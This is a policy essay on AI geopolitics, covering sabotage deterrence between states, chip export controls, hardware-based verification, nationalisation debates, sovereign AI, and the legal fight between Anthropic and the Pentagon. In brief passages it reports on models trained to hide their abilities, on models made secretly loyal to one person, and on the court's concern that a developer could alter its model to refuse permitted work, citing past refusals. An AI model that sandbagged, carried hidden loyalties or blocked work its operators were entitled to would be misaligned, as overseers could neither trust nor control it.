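A state might be able to stop a rival's AI project without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project, and that the fear of sabotage should deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

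The sabotage could begin with spying and hacking that quietly ruins a training run. If that failed, the attacker could cut the power to a data centre or bomb it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think great powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and find ways to inspect each other's projects.

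An attacker loses much less through sabotage than through war, so a threat of sabotage is easier to believe. The lower losses also make an attack more tempting, and the victim may retaliate.

Critics of the comparison with nuclear deterrence include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a state using sabotage has to act before its rival gains dominance, so it needs to know how far a secret research project has got. AI also improves gradually, with no obvious point at which a commercial product becomes a bid for dominance. A state may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or start a conflict over an ordinary commercial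 product if it acts on suspicion.

It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a finished model stored elsewhere. A delay of a few months could still matter if the leading country were only a few months ahead. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its response to Stuxnet is weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond to an attack on its data centres.

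### How long a lead lasts

Leads in AI have been short so far. In December 2026 the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the longest estimates put Chinese models nine months behind. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 agreed that China was unlikely to catch up with the United States in AI breakthroughs, but thought it might do better at building existing technology into its weapons and other systems. The country with the best model may therefore not gain the most military power from AI.

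Armies usually take years to buy a new weapon and learn to use it. A rival nine months behind in AI would therefore match the leader's current model long before the leader had deployed many weapons designed with it. A nine-month lead would probably change the odds of winning a war very little in a year.

Hacking is an exception, because an attacker can use a newly discovered software flaw at once. Anthropic judged its Mythos model so good at finding flaws that it first gave the model only to selected companies and organisations. By June 2026 the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Even a three-month lead could be valuable in hacking, although the advantage shrinks as defenders repair the flaws.

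The lag could also grow if companies keep their best systems private, because followers learn from the leaders' published methods and from using their models. The short lags of recent years are good evidence that no country has yet pulled far ahead, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took over most AI research.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has tried to preserve its lead by restricting China's access to chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and strengthened them a year later. BIS said they were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Further rules in December 2024 covered the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described their aim as delaying China's development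 of advanced AI.

The United States has sometimes loosened its policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best.

Chinese companies also got around the controls by renting chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese customers. A 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting.

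A new rule in November 2026 aimed to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to BIS (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

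The threshold for "significant" computing power equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using about 1,600 times as much. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company might still rent small amounts of computing power in many places, but it would struggle to train a frontier model that way.

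The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States has therefore tightened its control over chips while dropping a control on the models that companies train with them.

Companies may challenge the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to say export rules did not cover providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it more authority over remote access. BIS now claims that supplying chips for such rentals has been illegal since 2023. It will consider licences case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many it grants.

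Export controls have probably slowed China down, since Qian found that a shortage of chips and memory is what holds its models back. But Chinese models are still no more than a few months behind. It is too early to judge the new rule.

Export controls that work could also make the commitment problem worse, because they give China reason to expect to be weaker later. Taiwan, which China claims, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war there would probably stop production. If China already could not buy those chips, it would lose less from such a war than if it depended on them, while the United States would lose its main source of supply. This removes one reason for Beijing to keep the peace, though the other harms to China from a war over Taiwan would be far greater than the loss of chips.

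China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The US restrictions took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

### How oversight can look like preparation for war

A government judges how quickly a rival is advancing partly by watching how the rival treats its AI companies. This evidence is easy to misread because officials who test a model to prevent its misuse for hacking need the same early access, secrecy and expert staff as officials who want to use it for hacking.

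The Cairo Review describes such misreadings on both sides. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit its use of AI for national security. According to the article, Beijing is likely to see the June order restricting Anthropic's models in the same way, rather than as a dispute about safety. American analysts often treat China's influence over its AI companies as evidence that the state has effectively nationalised them.

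Some of this suspicion is justified. If the NSA is using Mythos against Chinese networks, Beijing is right to think that an American company's model has military value. The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in China's military industry. But China publishes little about its military, so the lack of public evidence is not very reassuring. Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, wrote in April 2026 that military AI was becoming a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

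Misreadings can reinforce each other. If Washington brings its AI companies closer to the state for safety reasons, Beijing may do the same for military reasons, which would seem to confirm Washington's fears. Pavel and colleagues warned in 2023 that an American government takeover of AI could start an arms race because other governments would fear being left behind.

### Talks between the United States and China

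The two governments have begun to discuss these risks. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

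A channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure by accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by the newspaper, says it is unclear how either government would currently assure the other that the break-in was not deliberate. But the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, and that person would have to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

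Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). At the summit, Xi proposed stronger communication and coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media (Diario Correo, *Xi Jinping pide a Trump cooperar para mantener la IA bajo control*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but they had not resolved their dispute over chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

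Talks like these can prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding. They do much less about a commitment problem, because a state that expects to fall behind still needs a limit on what its rival can do, and a way to check that the rival is keeping to it, even if it understands the rival's intentions. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

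### Checking limits with hardware

One obstacle to such a treaty is that inspectors who could see enough to verify that a rival was keeping to a limit might also see enough to steal its methods. Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would monitor the data and instructions going in and out. The monitoring processors in a data centre could combine their records and issue a signed statement that, for example, a model's training had used less than an agreed amount of computing power. The statement would not reveal the exact amount or anything else about the model. If somebody opened the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign statements, and it could also disable the chip.

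States could also use the devices to enforce rules, such as a ban on very large training runs that several governments have not approved. Or the leading country could let its rival run the leader's best model on protected chips. The rival could use the model in private but could not copy or alter it, and the leader could not take it away. In the example, either arrangement could keep the expected drop in a declining state's chances below the level at which it would fight.

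Both sides would have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could design them together, or that each bloc could supply its own processor and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they examined one device in every thousand, chosen at random, they would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100.

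A limit on computing power would not stop a country from gaining an advantage through better algorithms or from using existing models in new weapons. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can reliably test a model whose developer has trained it to hide its abilities. In 2025 they were confident that some version of the hardware was feasible, but said early versions might be less secure and support only simpler rules. Governments would also have to register, monitor or replace the powerful chips already in use, because a state could otherwise use them to train a forbidden model.

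## When does a government gain from concentrating AI, and when from spreading it?

Inspectors could check three AI projects far more easily than three hundred, so a government that wants to watch, secure and direct domestic AI has good reason to prefer having few developers. But each of those developers would be harder to discipline than one of many, and whoever captured one would gain much more.

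### Few developers or many

If AI models are worth stealing, the risk of theft rises with the number of developers. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 14% with three developers, 40% with ten and 79% with thirty. Thieves can copy a stolen model as often as they like, so one careless developer can undo the precautions of all the others.

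A merger would also pool scarce chips. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, combining the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic used would have given one project about 70% more than OpenAI had alone.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares these benefits with the costs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but a more tempting target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. In the example, if a single project's risk of theft rose to 15%, it would be slightly less safe than three ordinary developers. A government could also impose strict security on several companies without merging them.

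A government can discipline an AI developer more easily when there are several. The Pentagon could fall out with Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers. Competitors also have the skill and the motive to expose one another's faults, and they sell better products sooner and more cheaply to keep their customers. A sole developer could keep its best model to itself because it would have no rival to lose customers to.

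A government gets most of these benefits from the second and third developers, but each additional developer increases the risk of theft. If these were the only considerations, a government would probably want a handful of frontier developers, which is roughly what the United States has.

### What tips the balance

Whether a government gains more from concentrating AI or spreading it depends mostly on how dangerous the models are. If the worst thing people can do with a model is write propaganda, a leak does limited harm and the country gains more from wide use. If a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, a single leak might do more harm than wide use could justify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes deciding model by model, with developers releasing weights more openly only where a risk assessment shows that it is safe. This is sensible, but it relies on tests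 that can predict what people will do with a model after they have altered it.

Fear of a rival can give a government reasons both to concentrate AI and to spread it. A government that expects foreign spying wants fewer and better-guarded projects. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, an earlier report from the US Commerce Department, warned that rivals could use openly released American models to strengthen their armed forces, but also said that open weights could strengthen cooperation with allies.

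American companies' use of Chinese models gives Washington another reason to spread its own. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November 2026 congressional report on this use, which recommends that the United States build up its own open-weight models. OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to different AI models. In August, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much to use. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, but the figure also leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines. Rivalry with China gives Washington reason to restrict access to its best models and give away slightly weaker ones.

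It is much less clear that merging American developers would help the United States stay ahead. Forethought points out that pooled compute might speed up the work, but bureaucracy could slow it down, and China might respond by merging its own developers.

The type of regime matters because it affects who might end up controlling the AI. Democratic leaders who concentrate AI in the state have to expect their opponents to inherit it, which should make them cautious unless they plan to stay in power regardless. An autocrat doesn't expect to hand over power but has to fear the person who runs the project, much as Saddam Hussein feared able generals. That is a reason to keep several rival laboratories, as China does, although its leaders may allow so many only because competition is good for growth.

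### From watching to seizing

The Cairo Review expects American control to grow in stages, with seizure as a last resort.

| Step | What the government gains | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowledge of what developers are building | Reports on large training runs and data centres, model tests, incident reports |
| Conditional permission | A say in who may use a model and for what | Approved users, limits on releasing weights, a government decision on risky hacking or biology abilities |
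| Operational integration | Assured access for its own needs | Secret development work, secure sites, priority in the supply of chips and power |
| Seizure | Ownership or direct command | Formal nationalisation |

The earlier steps make the later ones possible, because a government cannot set conditions on a model it does not know about. Operational integration also makes the government more dependent on the company. An army that builds its planning around one company's model has more influence inside that company, but more to lose from a dispute with it.

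A government might be able to take control of frontier AI development without buying shares in AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the United States could try this under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. The government could direct scarce compute to its own project and so, in effect, stop anyone else from training a frontier model. A literal reading of the law seems to allow this, but experts dispute whether it would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

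An essay in the Cairo Review predicts that Washington will avoid a formal takeover of AI companies for as long as it can, because a takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, liability and the constitution. It expects the companies to become more like arms manufacturers, which remain private but do classified work and put the government first in a crisis. The essay describes this process, soft nationalisation, as already under way.

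The essay uses the term "state steering" for China. Beijing already influences its AI companies through registration rules, government purchasing, Party channels and the allocation of compute, so it would gain less from seizing them. It could also lose a lot, because the best engineers might leave and a laboratory that answered to bureaucrats might fall behind. China may therefore be further from formal nationalisation than many Americans assume, while directing its companies more closely than the United States does.

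The Chinese government risks gradually stifling its AI developers with too much supervision, while the US government risks leaving its developers alone until a crisis and then intervening hastily on doubtful legal authority.

### What could push either government further

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could move Washington to operational integration or beyond, and five that could lead Beijing to consider harsher measures. Many of the developments on the two lists correspond.

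| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | A model crosses a recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning | A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as serious unrest or the spread of forbidden information |
| Loss of oversight | Officials learn of a training run, a jump in ability or a release too late, or cannot evaluate it themselves | Developers use foreign data centres, cloud services or capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable |
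| Dependence | Frontier models become central to military operations | One developer or model becomes indispensable and resists the state's guidance |
| A rival's progress | China makes a breakthrough, finds a large source of compute abroad, or appears to threaten the US lead by combining frontier AI with its military | American or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China relies on companies whose interests differ from the state's |
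| War or crisis | Not listed separately | A crisis over Taiwan, a military confrontation with the United States, or sanctions that threaten access to compute |

Only Beijing's list includes the spread of politically sensitive information, which threatens the Party's rule more than the country's safety. The essay suggests that a rival's progress may be the most important trigger for Beijing. If so, an American breakthrough could cause the Chinese takeover that American officials fear, and a Chinese breakthrough could likewise cause an American one.

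These are one analyst's forecasts, and they would be hard to prove wrong because most of the triggers are matters of degree. A government can always decide that it hasn't reached the point of acting. The essay treats Anthropic's Mythos as an early version of the first American trigger, but Washington has not seized the company.

### The argument over ownership

People who want a single national AI project mostly fear that a hostile state will build the most powerful AI first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Such a project would give a few officials enormous power.

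Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should do this, but sets out ways to restrain those officials. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. Technical staff could call an emergency halt, and people could raise safety objections through a protected channel that required each one to be resolved. The project would also have plans for responding to an attempted power grab from within. Forethought doubts such checks would hold, and asks what would stop a project from ignoring them once it became powerful enough.

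Others want public ownership because they fear the companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and says that control of it is a "sovereignty question". He would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without compensating their owners. The danger is that this would give more power to the state, which Ackerman also distrusts. He complains that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security services. The Act gives its powers to the president, so confiscation would strengthen the part of government Ackerman trusts least, unless Congress arranged something else.

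Milder forms of public ownership would leave the companies in business. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* cites the Tennessee Valley, where Congress rejected Henry Ford's 1921 bid for a government dam and factories and later set up a public authority to run the power supply. It also describes proposals for public control of computing and electricity, for "golden shares" that would let a government veto decisions that endanger the public, and for non-voting shares that would pay citizens part of the profits.

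Only the golden share would help a government stop a dangerous release. Non-voting shares could replace some of the income that people lose to AI, but they would also give voters a reason to oppose any rule that reduced the companies' profits. A government that owned half a company would be tempted to avoid such rules for the same reason.

Adam Thierer rejects all these plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He fears political control of a technology that carries speech and ideas, and he also objects to equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He thinks competition reveals which products and companies work, whereas officials who co-own AI would have to decide which firms deserve support. He would deal with harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. This approach risks letting private companies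 grow very powerful, or release something dangerous, before general rules catch up. His case is strong while several companies compete on roughly equal terms, but it would be much weaker if one pulled far ahead, because the market would then have produced the concentration he wants to prevent.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long supported open models. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because AI will mediate all the information people receive. If anyone can run and alter a good model, no company or government can decide what everyone's assistant says. But nobody can withdraw an open model that proves dangerous. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter in favour of open weights, acknowledges this. Nvidia has a commercial interest in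 open weights, since everyone who runs a model needs chips.

Open weights are a less complete safeguard than LeCun suggests. They spread the models but not the compute, and five American companies own over 70% of that. They also depend on a few developers continuing to publish them. But they do make it much harder to control what people read, because even a model that is good but not the best can give a frank answer.

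LeCun thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom TVW also interviewed, believes that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". If he is right, whether anyone builds the technology matters more than who owns it, and open development would make it harder to stop people from building it. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay mostly about the dangers of a single project, concedes that spreading development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

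### How a cure for corporate power can help a coup

Nationalisation would take frontier models away from any company executive who wanted to use them to defy the government. But the government already commands the army and the police, so a national project would put them and the AI under the same person. While private companies hold the AI, a president who wanted to misuse it would need their cooperation, and an executive who wanted to seize power would still face the army.

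Forethought adds that insiders at a single project could more easily keep the best AI to themselves, because no Western competitor would have anything comparable. They could also more easily make it secretly loyal to one person, because fewer outside experts could discover the change.

A government could reduce these risks by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But it could withdraw that permission at any time, whereas independent competitors have to keep selling to survive. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought is very uncertain about this, but says that nobody should be very confident of the opposite.

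The argument is persuasive against merging all frontier developers into one, at least until someone designs checks that a powerful project could not ignore. It is much weaker against visibility or conditional permission, because a government can inspect several companies and forbid some of their releases while they remain independent.

### States without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to merge, license or seize, so they have to decide how much to rely on foreign ones. *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Zhenyu Wang, 2025) defines *sovereign AI* as a country's capacity to develop AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and companies. Sellers and politicians often use the term more loosely.

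Zhenyu Wang studied the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, and concluded that governments invest more in such capacity when their leaders see sharper international rivalry. This is plausible but hard to establish from these cases, because he chose only countries that had strengthened their capacity. A country that had not strengthened its capacity, even though its leaders felt threatened, would have been a better test.

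Governments want sovereign AI mainly so that nobody abroad can cut them off. Haefner (2026), in *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, warns that businesses locked into a foreign platform can lose their tools because of another government's decision. After the American order of June 2026, Anthropic's newest models were unavailable for 19 days, according to theCUBE Research's *Ecosystem Lock-Up*. A tax office or hospital that relied on such a model would have had to stop work or find another model.

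Brause and Mulani, in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, separate a country's control over its AI from its ability to keep that AI running through a shock. A government with a national data centre full of imported chips has control today, but in a few years it may be unable to replace them. Brause and Mulani class only the United States and China as fully sovereign. They rate the Netherlands as partly sovereign, probably because a Dutch company, ASML, makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. A country that supplies something essential can threaten to retaliate, which may protect it better than having a mediocre AI model of its own.

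Full independence is far too expensive for nearly every country. India has committed $1.1 billion to a national AI programme, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, an investment research article. That is about 0.15% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together planned to invest in 2026. The programme supports a large model for Indian languages, but Indian government platforms still run on Amazon's cloud.

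Even a modest national system costs more than renting computing capacity. Quartz reports that big cloud companies can supply the same capacity faster and more cheaply than a government building from scratch, because they have more bargaining power with Nvidia. The extra cost is a kind of insurance premium, so paying it makes most sense for services that a country could not do without for a few weeks.

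Much of what companies sell as sovereign AI provides only part of this insurance. Wright (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found products from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. According to *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026), buyers get more control over where their data is and whose law applies to it, but not over the underlying technology. A local court could protect citizens' records in an American company's local data centre, but it could not make the US government license the next shipment of chips. Nvidia offers its "AI Factories", data centres designed for AI, in more than 25 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*. TheCUBE Research puts Nvidia's income from sovereign AI at about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

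Buying from several countries helps only if the suppliers can replace one another. Sacra reports that Indonesia built its Sahabat-AI models with help from Google's cloud business, Nvidia, Alibaba's Qwen and China's Tsinghua University. If one supplier provides the chips, another the cloud and a third the base model, losing any of them could halt the work. Indonesia would then have to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing.

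### Why some prefer open weights

An open-weight model suits a government that fears being cut off, because no foreign ministry or company can switch off a downloaded copy. The government can also train the model further in its own language and keep confidential data on its own machines. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national model projects built at least partly on models from France's Mistral, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

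Policies meant to keep AI under American control could spread Chinese AI. The Cairo Review argues that each time Washington delays or restricts a model without explaining why, foreign buyers have another reason to prefer Chinese open-weight models, even if they are somewhat worse.

Open weights can make hacking and other misuse easier, because users can remove a model's safeguards. But a small state gains no protection by refusing to use them, since criminals can download a model released anywhere. It would still face the danger, without the benefit of using the models. A state whose own companies build frontier models does have a choice, because it can stop them from publishing the weights.

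The main weakness of relying on open weights is that the next model may not be released. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependence with another. CNAS, introducing its analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, says Beijing has announced draft export controls that could signal a retreat from its long-standing support for open weights. If China stopped publishing its best models, governments could keep the copies they had, but those copies would fall further behind with each new frontier release.

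## How has the United States tried to control its AI companies?

Unlike most countries, the United States is home to frontier AI developers. Since 2023 its presidents have used reporting duties, contract terms, a blacklist and a voluntary accord to influence what these companies build and whom they serve. They have done nearly all of this under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, or under no law.

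### Reporting duties, 2023–2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government when they were training a very powerful AI model, what their safety tests had found, and what large computing clusters they had. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department proposed more detailed reporting rules, but Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before those rules took effect.

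The Cairo Review argues that the order nevertheless made it normal for officials to expect information about frontier models. Some developers still let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, but only voluntarily. The Defense Production Act remained in force, and a year later the Pentagon threatened to use it to demand far more than reports.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

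Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over contract terms. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

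Anthropic's usage policy for the military already allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

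In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for military technology. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. It also believed that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of people's movements and use AI to combine millions of them into individual profiles.

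The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who should decide how the military uses AI. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, arguing that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the forces that rely on it. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

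Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers that might let an enemy spy on or sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how a company could be both a security risk and essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

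### Three penalties

A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred anyone who did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, and the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March.

The first two penalties went far beyond military work. They would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude from being a defence contractor. Both examples come from the *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, a March order in which the federal court in San Francisco provisionally ruled against the government. The Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company.

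The Pentagon did not act as if it feared sabotage. Anthropic pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Officials also kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the penalties, and told the company that the two sides were very close to a deal.

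### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the first law, section 3252. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three measures. Its lawyers had by then largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door once the Pentagon had installed it. The remaining justification was that the Pentagon did not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

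The second case, brought under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It reasoned that financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

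ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the legal test is what a company does, not why. They could therefore uphold the designation without disputing Lin's conclusions about the government's motives.

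The two courts also stressed different facts about Claude. Lin emphasised that Anthropic cannot reach a copy of the model after the Pentagon has installed it. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court emphasised that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. One refusal, in 2025, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

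Every AI developer trains its models and can change the next version, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any of them. Anthropic stood out because it had openly stated its limits. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection describes the danger persuasively, because a saboteur would hide a restriction rather than argue about it for months. But the majority is right that a tool can harm an army if it stops working at a critical moment, whatever the supplier's reasons.

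### The dispute in late 2026

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on Pentagon projects. They do not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors that built products on Claude could now breach a government contract by using them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors so far that it could apply to any government contractor, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad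 significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

That day Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war activities. He complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint was much broader than the one in the court record, where Anthropic refused only two uses. Michael may have been describing the company's standard terms, or exaggerating.

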